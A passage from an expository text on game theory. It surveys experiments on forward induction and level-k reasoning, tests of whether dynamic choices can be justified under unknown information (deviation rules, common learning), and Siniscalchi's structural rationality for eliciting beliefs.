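Both players moved toward forward induction, but second players moved far too little to make entry worthwhile. A first player who enters and proposes the unequal split averages at least 7 points only if the second player agrees at least seven times in nine, or 78 per cent of the time, but second players agreed 18 per cent of the time.

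Balkenborg and Nagel think fairness explains part of this. Some people would rather get nothing than accept 3 points while someone else gets 9. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt estimated from experiments with the ultimatum game that 40 to 70 per cent of people would reject such a split. If more than two ninths of second players would reject it, no first player can gain by entering in the hope of the unequal split.

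First players may care about fairness too. After giving up 7 points, 43 per cent of them proposed the equal split. An observer who assumes that people rank outcomes by their own points would have to call this irrational, but it makes sense for someone who prefers 6 points each to a split of 7 and 4. The results therefore count against assuming both that people reason by forward induction and that they care only about their own points, but they don't show which assumption is wrong.

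Fairness alone would also predict that more first players enter to reach the equal split. Balkenborg and Nagel suggest that they didn't because this takes four steps of reasoning, and even three are too many for most people. A simpler explanation is that first players didn't know which reply to expect. If they thought both replies equally likely, they would expect to earn only 4.5 points from proposing the unequal split. But this doesn't explain why forward induction has predicted play better in some experiments with a symmetric battle of the sexes, where neither way of coordinating stands out.

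In the final five rounds, players stated complete plans. Forward induction requires a second player to propose the unequal split after the first gives up the option, but only 19 per cent of plans combined this with the equal split in the other game. Another 77 per cent had the equal split in both games. Second players were more likely to plan for the unequal split if first players in their session had often entered and proposed it (a rank correlation of 0.63), so some of them may have learned this reply from experience rather than worked it out by reasoning.

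### Paying to play

Another test is to charge people a fee to play. Cachon and Camerer (1996), in *Loss-Avoidance and Forward Induction in Experimental Coordination Games*, studied games with several ways to coordinate, some of which were better for everyone. Subjects at first settled on poor ones. When the experimenters introduced a fee large enough to turn those outcomes into losses, subjects coordinated on better ones.

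If players can choose whether to pay the fee, forward induction can explain why coordination improves. A player who pays must expect to earn the fee back, so others can infer that the player is aiming for a good outcome. But coordination also improved when everyone had to pay, even though others could then infer nothing about a player's plans from the payment. Cachon and Camerer proposed that people avoid choices that are sure to lose money and expect others to avoid them too.

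A compulsory fee reduces every outcome by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. An observer who knows only the ranking can't predict how the fee affects play, because that depends on which outcomes are gains and which are losses.

A later experiment by Andreas Blume and colleagues gave better support to one form of forward induction. They used the stag hunt, in which two players do best if both take a risk, but either can play safe. Players could pay a small fee to send a message beforehand. The fee greatly reduced the number of messages, but players could still coordinate on the better outcome about as often as when messages were free. Versions of forward induction that start from an equilibrium can explain this, because they let a player draw conclusions from the other's decision not to pay for a message. Versions based only on beliefs about rationality, like the one Guarino uses,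 make no prediction in this game.

### Computer opponents

In Reny's game, the difference between the two kinds of reasoning appears only after a move that neither predicts. In *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016) had a computer play Ann's role and often make that move by continuing at turn 1. Their subjects were 50 students at the University of Groningen who knew little or no game theory. The instructions explained that the computer always made the best response to some plan it attributed to the student, and that it didn't learn from earlier games.

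After 14 practice games, each student played each of six games eight times, with the layout changed each time to make repeats hard to recognise. One was Reny's game. Another was a standard centipede game, which differed only in that the computer got 2 for stopping at turn 1 and 3 for stopping at turn 3, rather than 3 and 2. In this version, continuing once and then stopping can be a rational plan for the computer, so a student who reasons by forward induction should stop at turn 2, as under backward induction.

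The computer's first move was usually not what made students continue in Reny's game. Of the 50 students, 42 continued at least as often in this game as in the standard one, which seemed to favour forward induction. But the students also played a shortened version of Reny's game that began at turn 2. The computer had not yet moved in this version, so there was no surprising move to explain, and a student using either kind of reasoning would stop. Yet 24 students continued more often in the shortened game than in the full one. Only six did the opposite, four of them by a small margin.

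Ghosh and colleagues suggest that students considered the computer's attitude to risk. At turn 3 of Reny's game, the computer can stop and get 2, or continue and get 4 if the student allows it. In the standard game, continuing would mean giving up a certain 3. Many students may have thought the computer more likely to gamble when it had less to lose. One wrote that the computer took "the option with the highest expected value". Only one student's explanation fitted both forward induction and that student's own choices.

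Two other games, which had relevant ties, gave similar results. Of the 50 students, 47 continued at least as often in the game where forward induction required it as in a comparison game where it didn't. But when the first game began without the computer's opening move, 17 students continued more often than in the full version, and only 12 continued less often. The students had little reason to think hard about any of the games, since they received 10 euros for taking part and only 4 cents for each point.

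The same team and Harmen de Weerd ran a follow-up study, *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017), with 50 new participants and payoffs chosen to make such calculations less likely. Participants still slightly favoured the choice that forward induction predicts, but most described their strategies in terms of risk.

Chlaß and Perea (2016), in *How do people reason in dynamic games?*, studied another rival explanation, that the surprising move was a mistake. They also used a computer opponent, which usually chose rationally but chose at random with a small probability that participants knew. Whether participants reasoned forward or backward depended on their personality and on whether they thought the computer's first move was a rational choice or a mistake.

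The outside-option game shows why even rare mistakes matter. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Ann chooses at random at each point. If she is rational, he expects her to enter with probability 20 per cent and then always play T. The chance that she enters is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23, and the chance that she enters and plays T is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.205. If she enters, Bob should therefore expect T with probability of about 89 per cent.

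If Bob expects a rational Ann to enter only 2 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives a probability of 63 per cent. If the numbers in the game's table are his utilities, L is better for him only if the probability of T is above 75 per cent, so he should pick L in the first case and R in the second.

Strong belief in rationality would require Bob to pick L in both cases, because a rational Ann could have entered. But once he allows for mistakes, her entry no longer has probability zero, and Bayes' rule determines what he should believe. Forward induction is then a good guide only if rational entry is common enough compared with mistakes.

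### How many steps do people reason?

Forward induction takes three rounds of elimination in the outside-option game, and some players may not reason that far. Lin and Palfrey (2024), in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, propose the same kind of model as Hu and colleagues used. Level-0 players choose at random, and players at higher levels expect opponents at lower levels than their own. A surprising move changes a player's estimate of the opponent's level.

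In the outside-option game, level-k reasoning can lead to the opposite conclusion from forward induction. We again treat the numbers in the table as utilities. A level-1 Ann expects Bob to choose at random, so entering and playing T is worth 1.5 to her and she takes the 2. At higher levels she thinks L is even less likely and also stays out. Only a level-0 Ann enters, so Bob concludes from her entry that she chooses at random. T and D are then equally likely, which makes R worth 1.5 to him and L worth 0.5, so he plays R.

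This prediction depends on more than the ranking. If Ann's utility from z2 were 10 instead of 3, she would enter at level 1 and play T. Bob would then pick L if he thought level-1 players were common enough.

People may fail to reason by forward induction even when they are able to. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, tested this with games that relabelled some players' choices. In a simple version, Bob plays two games in which his payoffs are the same but Ann's choices have different labels. If he thinks she has no method of choosing, he has no reason to play differently in the second game. If he is certain that she is rational, only one pair of choices is best for him. If he changes his choice between games but doesn't choose that pair, he must have thought about her method without being certain that it was rational.

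By this kind of test, at least 60 per cent of subjects could reason further about their opponents than their belief in others' rationality led them to. These subjects also earned more on average than the rest, so doubting other people's rationality may have been sensible. In *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, Liu and Ziegler (2025) make a related theoretical argument that the levels researchers estimate from choices can reflect people's beliefs about their opponents rather than a limit on their own thinking.

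People may also think that an opponent can reason further than they can, which the usual models rule out. In *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025) asked participants to play two games and then measured how much they valued each. In one, the opponent had a choice that was best whatever the participant did. Participants who think the opponent is rational but reasons fewer steps than they do should value the other game more.

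About half of all choices contradicted this prediction. Among participants who believed their opponent was rational, the proportion was 64 per cent. About 72 per cent of participants showed the same pattern whether their opponent was an undergraduate or a doctoral student in economics. The test doesn't depend on attitudes to risk or on concern for the opponent, so neither can explain the result.

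*High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022; revised 2026) raises doubts about the assumption that players are rational. It examines more than 40 years of an American television game show in which contestants play in turn and backward induction gives the best strategy. Contestants often failed to follow that strategy even with large prizes at stake, so the small payments in laboratory experiments can't fully explain such failures.

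In *Facing the Grim Truth*, by Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), subjects knew exactly how their opponent would play. They repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Their opponent was a computer that cooperated until they defected once and then defected for good. Only 1 to 3 per cent of subjects always chose as the theory of rational choice predicts, and only 3 to 8 per cent did so at least 95 per cent of the time. An observer who applied an exact test to every choice would therefore reject rational choice for almost everyone, even with the correct beliefs.

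### What the assumption adds, and what it risks

In a game of perfect information without relevant ties, forward and backward induction lead to the same path, so an observer who sees only the path doesn't need to choose between them. The greater risk is that the players follow neither. In long centipede games, for example, people often continue for several turns, although the first player would stop immediately under either kind of reasoning.

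The choice matters more in the outside-option game. In the earlier example where everyone knows that Ann ranks z1 above z4 and z5, she is certain of L if she trusts Bob to reason by forward induction.

| What Ann does | Rankings left if she is rational | Rankings left if she is also certain of L |
|---|---|---|
| Enters and plays T | 16 | 10 |
| Stays out | 36 | 30 |

The extra assumption eliminates six rankings in each case. If Ann enters, all six have z3 above z1, and an observer can often rule them out without any theory of how Bob reasons. For example, z3 may be a failure to coordinate that leaves both players with nothing. The observer can then infer that Ann prefers z2 to z1 by assuming only that she is rational, since she had no other good reason to enter.

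If she stays out, the six rankings are those that place z2 above z1 and z1 above z3. A player with one of these rankings wants to reach z2 but may stay out because she fears that Bob will pick R. First players in the Bonn experiment were in this position if they cared only about their own points, and most second players would have made the choice they feared. An observer who assumed that first players trusted forward induction would have concluded, in 88 per cent of cases, that they preferred 7 points to 9. To infer a ranking from a decision to stay out, the observer needs separate evidence of what the player expected.

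## What if the observer does not know what the agent knew?

In the earlier games, everything Ann could learn during play was part of the tree, so the observer knew what she had seen even without knowing what she expected. Outside such games, people often learn things between actions that nobody else sees. A company that turned down a settlement may accept a smaller one a month later because its main witness has withdrawn. An observer who hasn't heard about the witness might conclude that the company doesn't know what it wants.

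In *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, Henrique de Oliveira and Rohit Lamba study a single agent whose information the observer doesn't know. The agent doesn't know the state of the world, such as whether a market will grow, but she starts with a probability for each state. In every period she receives a signal that may be informative about the state, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and acts. Her final payoff depends on the state and all her actions.

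The observer sees the actions and knows the agent's utility for every combination of actions and state, but not her initial beliefs or signals. A sequence of actions is justifiable if, for some initial beliefs and some signals, an agent who maximises expected utility would take those actions with positive probability.

### An investment that looks foolish

Suppose a chief executive can fund a project that needs two rounds of investment, each costing 1. The completed project returns 4 if conditions are good and nothing if they are bad.

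| State | Don't invest | Invest, then pull back | Invest twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Bad | 0 | −1 | −2 |

If she invests once and then pulls back, she loses 1 in either state, while not investing would have lost her nothing. De Oliveira and Lamba say that a sequence, or a lottery over sequences, apparently dominates another sequence if it does better in every state.

But her choice is justifiable. Suppose she initially thinks conditions are good with probability 80 per cent and expects to learn the truth before the second round. Her expected profit from investing is then 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. One time in five she learns that conditions are bad and pulls back, losing 1 instead of 2. Comparing that loss only with not investing ignores the profit she hoped to make by continuing.

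The observer can still use apparent dominance as a first check. If nothing apparently dominates a sequence, then by Pearce's theorem the sequence is the best choice for some belief about the state. An agent who holds that belief and learns nothing more will carry out the sequence.

### Deviation rules

To show that a sequence is a mistake, the observer has to find a better plan that the agent could have followed with whatever information she had. De Oliveira and Lamba do this with deviation rules, which replace each sequence the agent might have chosen with another sequence or a lottery over sequences. The replacement for an action can depend on that action and earlier ones in the original sequence, but not on later ones.

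The rule can't use later actions because the agent may not yet know what they will be. "Don't invest if you are going to pull back" would have saved the executive 1, but she couldn't have followed it because when she first invested, she didn't know that she would pull back. She could have followed "never invest", but that would have cost her a profit of 2 in cases where she would have invested twice and conditions were good.

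A deviation rule truly dominates a sequence if it meets two conditions:

- Whenever the agent would have chosen that sequence, the rule gives her a higher expected utility in every state.
- Whenever she would have chosen any other sequence, the rule gives her at least as high an expected utility in every state.

De Oliveira and Lamba's main theorem is that a sequence is unjustifiable if and only if some deviation rule truly dominates it. No rule truly dominates investing and then pulling back, so that sequence is justifiable.

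The observer does not have to consider every possible set of signals, because one rule is enough to exclude a sequence and one set of signals is enough to justify it. If such a rule exists, a computer can find it by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

### Why a single rule is enough

If a rule dominates a sequence, an agent who sometimes chooses that sequence could do better by applying the rule to her whole strategy. She gains whenever she would have chosen the sequence and never loses otherwise, whatever her signals mean. Her original strategy therefore wasn't optimal.

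For the converse, suppose that no beliefs and signals justify a sequence a. We can replace any signals with recommendations to take the actions that the agent would have taken after seeing them. Any reason to disobey the recommendations would also have been a reason to change her original strategy. When the signals are recommendations, her possible strategies are exactly the deviation rules, because her action at each point can depend only on the recommendations so far.

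Let γ(b, ω) be the probability that she is recommended the sequence b and the state is ω. Her expected gain from using a deviation rule D instead of obeying is the sum, over all sequences and states, of

γ(b, ω) × [u(D(b), ω) − u(b, ω)].

Because a is unjustifiable, for every γ that assigns positive probability to a, there is a rule with a positive expected gain. This rule could differ for each γ, but the theorem requires one rule that works for all of them. The minimax theorem allows a similar step in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If a player can always win after seeing the opponent's strategy, some mixed strategy wins without seeing it. The standard version doesn't apply here because the probability of a must be positive but can be arbitrarily close to zero, so de Oliveira and Lamba proved a version that does.

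The resulting rule must dominate the sequence a. Its gain is positive when γ puts all its weight on a and any single state, so it improves on a in every state. If it made the agent worse off for some other sequence in some state, a γ with nearly all its weight on that sequence and state would produce an expected loss, which is impossible.

### How many executives can pull back?

An observer with data on many executives who face the same decision can rule out some patterns of behaviour even though each individual choice is justifiable. Suppose all the executives invest once, then a share g pull back and the rest invest a second time. Even if everyone who invests twice finds good conditions, the average payoff is −g + 2(1 − g). This is negative if g is more than two thirds, and the executives would have done better on average by never investing.

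However, up to two thirds of executives can pull back. Suppose the chance of good conditions is one third and executives learn whether conditions are good after the first round. Investing has an expected payoff of 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0, so they are willing to start, and two thirds of them will pull back.

The observer can apply a stricter test if they also know which projects had good conditions. Suppose 60 per cent of executives pull back and 40 per cent invest twice, which is within the limit. If half of those who invest twice face bad conditions, the average payoff is −0.6 + 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.6. The executives would have done better by not investing, so no signals can justify their behaviour.

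Both tests assume that the executives' signals are independent. If they all follow the same market, and it looks promising at first and then collapses, they could all reasonably invest and then pull back. The quality of their information can differ, because a population made up of several groups stays within the limit if each group does.

The two-thirds limit also depends on knowing the utilities. If a successful project had a utility of V instead of 2, the limit would be V/(V + 1). The ranking of outcomes sets no maximum for V, so an observer who knows only the ranking can't rule out any share below 100 per cent.

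### Waiting to choose a technology

In de Oliveira and Lamba's other example, a firm must choose between technologies X and Y without knowing which will be better. It can choose now or wait, but waiting multiplies its payoff by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1.

| State | X now | Y now | Wait, then X | Wait, then Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is better | 5 | 3 | 5δ | 3δ |
| Y is better | 3 | 5 | 3δ | 5δ |

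The firm can get at most 5δ by waiting and at least 3 by choosing now, so waiting is a mistake if δ is below 3/5. But tossing a coin between X and Y now has an expected payoff of 4 in either state, so the rule "whenever you would have waited, toss a coin instead" truly dominates waiting if δ is below 4/5.

Waiting is justifiable if δ is at least 4/5, because a firm that thinks the two states equally likely and expects to learn the truth gets 5δ by waiting, at least as much as the 4 it can expect by choosing now.

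Data on many firms can raise this lower limit on δ. If most firms wait and then choose X, each could have predicted that it would probably choose X and adopted it at once. For any δ of at least 4/5, the largest justifiable share of firms that wait and then choose X is 3 − 2/δ.

For example, suppose δ is 0.9 and a rule replaces waiting with an immediate choice of X with probability 95 per cent and Y with probability 5 per cent. The rule gains 0.4 in either state for each firm that would have waited and chosen X, and loses at most 1.4 for each firm that would have waited and chosen Y. It therefore raises the average payoff if more than 1.4/1.8, or about 78 per cent, of the firms that would have waited would have chosen X.

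An observer who sees a share s of firms wait and then choose X can conclude that δ is at least 2/(3 − s). This bound exceeds 4/5 only when s is more than one half. If s is 90 per cent, δ must be at least 0.95. The share of firms that wait cannot by itself raise the bound above 4/5, because at δ = 4/5 all of them could wait if half then chose X and half Y.

### Waiting when only the ranking is known

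The coin toss matters only if the observer can compare a lottery with a sure outcome. We can work out how much of the limit remains if the payoffs are sums of money and the observer knows only that the firm prefers more to less.

If 5δ is less than 3, waiting is still a mistake, because its best outcome is worse than the worst outcome of choosing now. Waiting is also a mistake if 5δ is exactly 3, because the firm must think that at least one of the technologies might be better, and by choosing that one now it gets at least 3 and possibly 5.

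If 5δ is more than 3, some utilities justify waiting. We can give 5 a utility of 1, 3 a utility of 0, and 5δ a utility of at least one half, because the ranking only requires 5δ to fall between the other two. For a firm that thinks the states equally likely and expects to learn the truth if it waits, waiting is then at least as good as choosing now, since either technology has an expected utility of one half.

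An observer who knows only the ranking can therefore infer from a single decision to wait that δ is greater than 3/5, instead of at least 4/5. If δ is between these values, waiting also reveals something about the firm's attitude to risk. Suppose the observer knows that δ is 0.7. If the firm waits, it must value 3.5 for certain at least as much as an even chance of 5 or 3, because otherwise tossing a coin would truly dominate waiting. The observer can draw this conclusion without knowing anything about the firm's information.

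De Oliveira and Lamba show that the earlier result about risk aversion also holds for sequences of choices, so a justifiable sequence remains justifiable when the agent becomes more risk-averse and the ranking stays the same. The argument is the same, except that a deviation rule replaces the dominating mixture. In the technology example, a firm whose utility is the logarithm of its payoff could justify waiting when δ is as low as √15/5 ≈ 0.775.

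### From unknown information to preferences

In the technology example, the observer can treat δ as an unknown feature of the firm's preferences and use the firm's choice to narrow the range of possible values. Econometricians call this partial identification. De Oliveira and Lamba apply it to any family of utility functions with an unknown parameter. Each deviation rule excludes the parameter values at which it dominates the observed behaviour, and the values that no rule excludes are exactly those for which some information justifies the behaviour. An observer who checks only a few rules may keep values that other rules would exclude, but will never exclude the true value if the agent is rational.

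The same approach works for rankings. Suppose we see the executive invest and then pull back, but don't know how she ranks the four possible outcomes: not investing, pulling back, success and failure. Without ties, 24 rankings are possible.

| What the observer assumes | What her actions require | Rankings left out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| She learned nothing between the rounds | Pulling back is above not investing, and above success or failure | 10 |
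| She may have learned something between the rounds | Something is above not investing, and pulling back is above success or failure | 12 |

Allowing for new information adds only two possible rankings. One is the ranking in the executive's table of payoffs, which from best to worst is success, not investing, pulling back, and failure. The other swaps success and failure. An observer who assumes that she learned nothing therefore rules out her true ranking and concludes that she would rather start a project and abandon it than never start.

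Researchers who study changes of mind face the same difficulty. People may revise an earlier choice because they have learned something, but researchers often treat the revision as a sign of time inconsistency, a change in preferences that undermines people's own plans. In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) study single-peaked preferences, where people have a favourite option and like the others less the further they are from it. They show that choices made in advance and again later rule out time consistency only if the later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of the earlier one. Such complete reversals are rare, so researchers need additional assumptions or different evidence. Strack and Taubinsky show that time inconsistency can be identified when preferences over the options can be "priced out".

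### When actions produce information

De Oliveira and Lamba assume that the agent's signals don't depend on her actions. But investing in a project is sometimes the only way to find out whether it is any good. Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games*, let the signals depend on earlier actions and found that some truly dominated sequences then become justifiable.

In their example, a person chooses left, centre or right in each of two periods, and the payoffs from the two periods add up.

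| State | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre is correct | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right is correct | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose she chooses left and then centre. A deviation rule whose only change is to replace left in the first period with a coin toss between centre and right gains one half in either state, so it truly dominates her sequence.

Now suppose that choosing left reveals the state and the other actions reveal nothing. If the agent thinks the states are equally likely, she can choose left and then the correct action, for a total of 1. If she guesses in both periods, she also expects a total of 1, so left is as good as any other choice. If payoffs in the second period counted double, left would be strictly better, with a total of 2 against 1.5. The deviation rule goes wrong because under it she abandons left but still acts on the information that only left provides.

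Makris and Renou replace true dominance with a more demanding condition, sure dominance. The alternative plan must improve on the original sequence in every state, and do no harm to any other sequence, whatever recommendations the agent receives after she first departs from the original sequence. They prove that when information can depend on actions, a sequence is unjustifiable exactly when some plan surely dominates it.

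The lower limit of 4/5 for the waiting firm still holds after this change. If the firm tosses a coin and chooses now, it has no further decisions to make, so the information it would have gained by waiting doesn't matter.

Makris and Renou's framework also covers games in which the observer doesn't know what players could see of each other's moves. In one of their examples, both players get 1 in equilibrium if the second player learns nothing about the first player's move. If the second player can see the move, both can get 2. With a particular partial signal, the first player can average 2.5 and the second 1.

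### Several people with the same information

An observer who knows neither an agent's preferences nor her information can usually explain almost any series of choices. *Dynamic Choice and Common Learning* (Deb and Renou, 2021) shows that the observer can learn more by comparing the choices of several people who have the same information.

In the paper's main example, two employers see the same six job applications, three from men (M1 to M3) and three from women (F1 to F3).

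| | M1 | M2 | M3 | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 invites? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Employer 2 invites? | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Each employer wants to interview productive applicants and avoid unproductive ones. An employer should invite an applicant if the probability that the applicant is productive is above a threshold. The threshold equals the loss from inviting an unproductive applicant, divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from missing a productive one. Employers may have different thresholds, but Deb and Renou assume that all employers have the same beliefs about each applicant.

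The decisions about M2 and F2 contradict this model. Employer 1 invited M2 but not F2, so the shared estimate must have been higher for M2 than for F2. Employer 2 did the opposite, so the estimate for F2 must have been higher. Deb and Renou call this pattern a cycle, and they prove that a set of choices is justifiable if and only if it contains no cycle.

If there is no cycle, then for any two people, one of them says yes whenever the other does. The observer can therefore rank everyone from most to least willing to say yes and assign thresholds in that order, starting with the lowest. In each period, some belief lies above the thresholds of everyone who said yes and below those of everyone who said no.

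Taken separately, the decisions about men and the decisions about women contain no cycle. An observer can therefore explain all the decisions by supposing that at least one employer has different thresholds for men and women. Employer 1 has a lower threshold than Employer 2 for men and a higher one for women. Deb and Renou describe this as suggestive evidence of taste-based discrimination, in which employers treat groups differently because of their preferences rather than their beliefs about productivity. The observer learns the order of the thresholds but not their values.

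The test assumes that each choice is strictly better than the alternative. Otherwise, any choices would fit a model in which everyone has the same threshold and the shared belief always equals it. But the observer doesn't have to know whether each employer prefers productive applicants. Reversing one employer's preference would remove the cycle between M2 and F2, but create another between applicants both employers invited and applicants both rejected.

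The assumption of shared beliefs is much harder to drop. If people can receive any private signals, every set of choices is justifiable, even if everyone has the same utilities. Deb and Renou also tried an intermediate assumption, that people always agree on which state a new piece of evidence favours, but not on how strong the evidence is. Under this assumption, if the state never changes, the observer can rule out only cycles between consecutive periods and can no longer rank people's thresholds. If the state can change, the observer can rule out nothing.

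This weakens the evidence of discrimination, because productivity can differ between applicants. Perhaps Employer 2 knew the person who wrote M2's reference and didn't trust it. The two employers would then have had different beliefs about M2, and a single threshold for each employer could explain all their decisions. Experimenters who send out fictitious applications can give employers the same documents but can't ensure that employers interpret them the same way.

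The choices also don't show whether people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Deb and Renou found that whenever some series of shared beliefs explains the choices, a Bayesian could have arrived at those beliefs after seeing suitable signals. An observer can therefore test whether people hold the same beliefs without knowing how they formed them.

### Choosing what to learn

Sometimes an observer can see which source of information a person chooses, such as a newspaper subscription, but not what the person learns from it or already knows. In *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals*, Whitmeyer and Williams (2024, revised 2026) show when one source is at least as good as another for every series of decisions, whatever other information the person has. This is true exactly when, in every period, the better source has either revealed the state or given the person everything the other source would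 have shown by then.

An observer could use this condition to test whether one source of information dominates another. If one source meets it and costs no more than the other, no preferences or private information would make the other more valuable. If neither source meets it, some decision problem and some additional information could justify either choice.

Greater accuracy is not enough to meet the condition. Someone who already has a source that is right 75 per cent of the time gains nothing from a second copy of it, but might gain from an independent source that is right only two thirds of the time.

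A person may even have a good reason to consult the less accurate source first. Whitmeyer and Williams adapt an example from Greenshtein (1996) in which the state is "right" with probability 80 per cent and "left" otherwise, and the person must eventually choose one of two options.

| Option | State is left | State is right |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0.9 |
| R | 0 | 1 |

After consulting one source, she can choose at once or pay a fee of less than about 0.02 to consult the other. Her best plan is to pick L without paying if the first source indicates that the state is left. If it indicates right, she pays for the second source and picks R only if that source also indicates right.

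The more accurate source is correct 75 per cent of the time and indicates "right" with probability 65 per cent. The weaker one is correct two thirds of the time and indicates "right" with probability 60 per cent. She makes the same final choice in either order, but she pays the fee less often if she starts with the weaker source. An observer who concluded from this order that she didn't care about accuracy would be mistaken.

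## Can an agent's beliefs be checked?

Many inferences in games depend on what one player expected of another. When Ann enters the outside-option game and plays T, an observer who thinks she was certain of L concludes that she likes z2 at least as much as z1. If nobody can check what Ann believed, that conclusion depends on the observer's guess about her belief.

How an observer could check an agent's belief depends on whether the belief is about a move the observer later sees, a move at an information set that play never reaches, or what another player believes.

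### Moves that the observer sees

Experimenters often let people bet on what they expect, because people have little reason to think hard when they are only asked. Suppose Ann has entered and Bob has not yet moved. The experimenter offers her either a prize if Bob picks L or a lottery ticket with a 60 per cent chance of the same prize. If she takes the bet on L, she must think L at least 60 per cent likely. Offers with other percentages narrow the range in which her estimate could lie.

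The experimenter learns about Ann's belief from her choice between two ways of winning. Bob's move settles the bet but doesn't test her belief, because she may have been 90 per cent sure of L even if he picks R.

### Moves that never happen

Siniscalchi (2022) explains in *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games* why ordinary bets can't reveal some beliefs. His example is the outside-option game with the numbers used earlier, now treated as utilities. Ann and Bob each get 2 if Ann stays out. If she enters, T and L give Ann 3 and Bob 1, D and R give Ann 1 and Bob 3, and any other pair of moves gives both 0.

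Suppose Ann stays out because she expects Bob to choose R, and Bob would choose R after entry because he would expect D. An experimenter could plan to offer Bob a bet on D once Ann enters, but Ann never enters. The experimenter could instead ask Bob beforehand how likely he thinks In-T and In-D are, and calculate what he would believe after entry. But Bob is certain that Ann will choose Out, so both probabilities are zero and Bayes' rule leaves his belief after entry undefined.

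Ann's expectation is just as hard to check. If she bets on R at the start and then stays out, Bob never moves and nobody can settle the bet. She knows this when she places it, so she might as well bet on L.

The experimenter could force Ann to enter now and then, whatever she chose. Siniscalchi objects that this would change how Bob reasons. Bob can infer T from Ann's entry only because she gave up 2 to play, so he can infer nothing from it if she had no choice. The beliefs he reports in the altered game may therefore differ from those he holds in the original.

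The problem lies in the theory as well as in the design of experiments. Sequential rationality requires Bob to respond well to entry if it happens. Before the game, however, he compares his options by expected utility. If he gives entry probability zero, what he would believe after it can't affect any choice he makes beforehand. As long as Ann stays out, a Bob who would expect T after entry may behave just like one who would expect D. Siniscalchi (2020), in *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, describes this as a tension within the standard theory, which uses beliefs after surprises to predict behaviour but gives no way to detect them from earlier choices.

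### Structural rationality

Siniscalchi's remedy is a slightly stricter standard called structural rationality. It requires players to assume that every information set at which they might move could be reached, even if that is extremely unlikely.

To define it, we start with a player's conditional belief system. A perturbation of these beliefs is a sequence of probability distributions p1, p2, p3 and so on over the opponents' strategies. Each distribution gives every one of the player's information sets a positive probability of being consistent with the opponents' strategies. As the sequence goes on, the beliefs we get by conditioning on an information set approach the beliefs the player actually holds there. A strategy s is structurally rational if, for some perturbation,

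U(s, pk) ≥ U(t, pk) for every strategy t and every k,

where U is the player's expected utility at the start of the game.

Suppose Bob is certain of Out but would give D a probability of 70 per cent after entry. We can perturb his beliefs by giving entry a small probability ε and splitting it 70 to 30 between In-D and In-T. Planning R then adds ε × 0.7 × 3 = 2.1ε to his expected utility, and planning L adds ε × 0.3 × 1 = 0.3ε. R is better however small ε is, so he should plan R even though he doesn't expect to use the plan.

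The idea comes from Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand equilibrium of 1975, in which players allow for small mistakes. Structural rationality is more permissive, because different perturbations can justify different strategies. If two surprises are possible, a player doesn't have to decide which is more likely.

Every structurally rational strategy is also sequentially rational, and Siniscalchi shows that the converse holds if there are no ties of certain kinds among the payoffs. In one of his examples with a tie, Ann can stop at once and get 2. If she continues, Bob can either stop, which also gives her 2, or let her move again, in which case she can take 4. If she is certain that Bob will stop, sequential rationality allows her to stop or continue. Structural rationality requires her to continue, because she can't lose by continuing and might gain. An observer who assumes structural rationality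 and sees her stop can therefore rule out some rankings with ties that would otherwise remain possible.

### Placing the bet at the start

Suppose the experimenter offers Bob two options before play begins. One gives him 1 unit of utility if Ann's plan is In-D. The other gives him 0.5 units if she plans to enter, whatever she would do next. Neither gives him anything if she plans to stay out.

If Bob assigns probability zero to entry, both options are worth nothing to him and he can pick either. If he assigns it a small probability ε, the bet on D is worth 0.7ε and the alternative 0.5ε. Since ε multiplies both values, its size doesn't affect which is larger, and he should bet on D just as he would if Ann had already entered.

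The experimenter still needs a way to settle the bet when Ann stays out. Siniscalchi's procedure does this by recording everyone's plans:

1. Each player states a plan and chooses a bet on the others' stated plans.
2. The experimenter selects one player at random to play the original game, and carries out the other players' stated plans. The other players receive a fixed payment.
3. The selected player receives one of three rewards, with equal chances: the payoff from the game, the payoff from the bet, or a small bonus if the player's moves matched the stated plan.

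The experimenter can now settle Ann's bet on R even if she stays out, because Bob has stated what he would do. The bonus gives Bob a reason to state the plan he would really follow, including his reply to an entry he doesn't expect.

This also supports the strategy method. In Selten's original version, subjects commit to a plan, whereas in Siniscalchi's they announce one and remain free to depart from it. He proves that structurally rational players will state plans they would follow in the original game, provided their beliefs about each other's stated plans match their beliefs about each other's play.

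The support doesn't extend to the full strategy method, in which Ann must also say what she would do after entering, even if she plans to stay out. The bonus doesn't depend on that answer. Under structural rationality, players allow for surprising moves by others but not for departures from their own plans.

### What the bets assume about the agent

Bob has a strict reason to bet correctly, but it can be arbitrarily weak. If he believes entry is almost impossible, he gains almost nothing by thinking about what would follow it. An experimenter can look for careless answers by offering several bets. For example, Bob can't think T and D are each at least 60 per cent likely after entry, so he shouldn't choose both a bet on T and a bet on D over an alternative worth 0.6. Consistent answers would suggest that he took the question seriously, though he could still have invented the belief when the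 experimenter asked.

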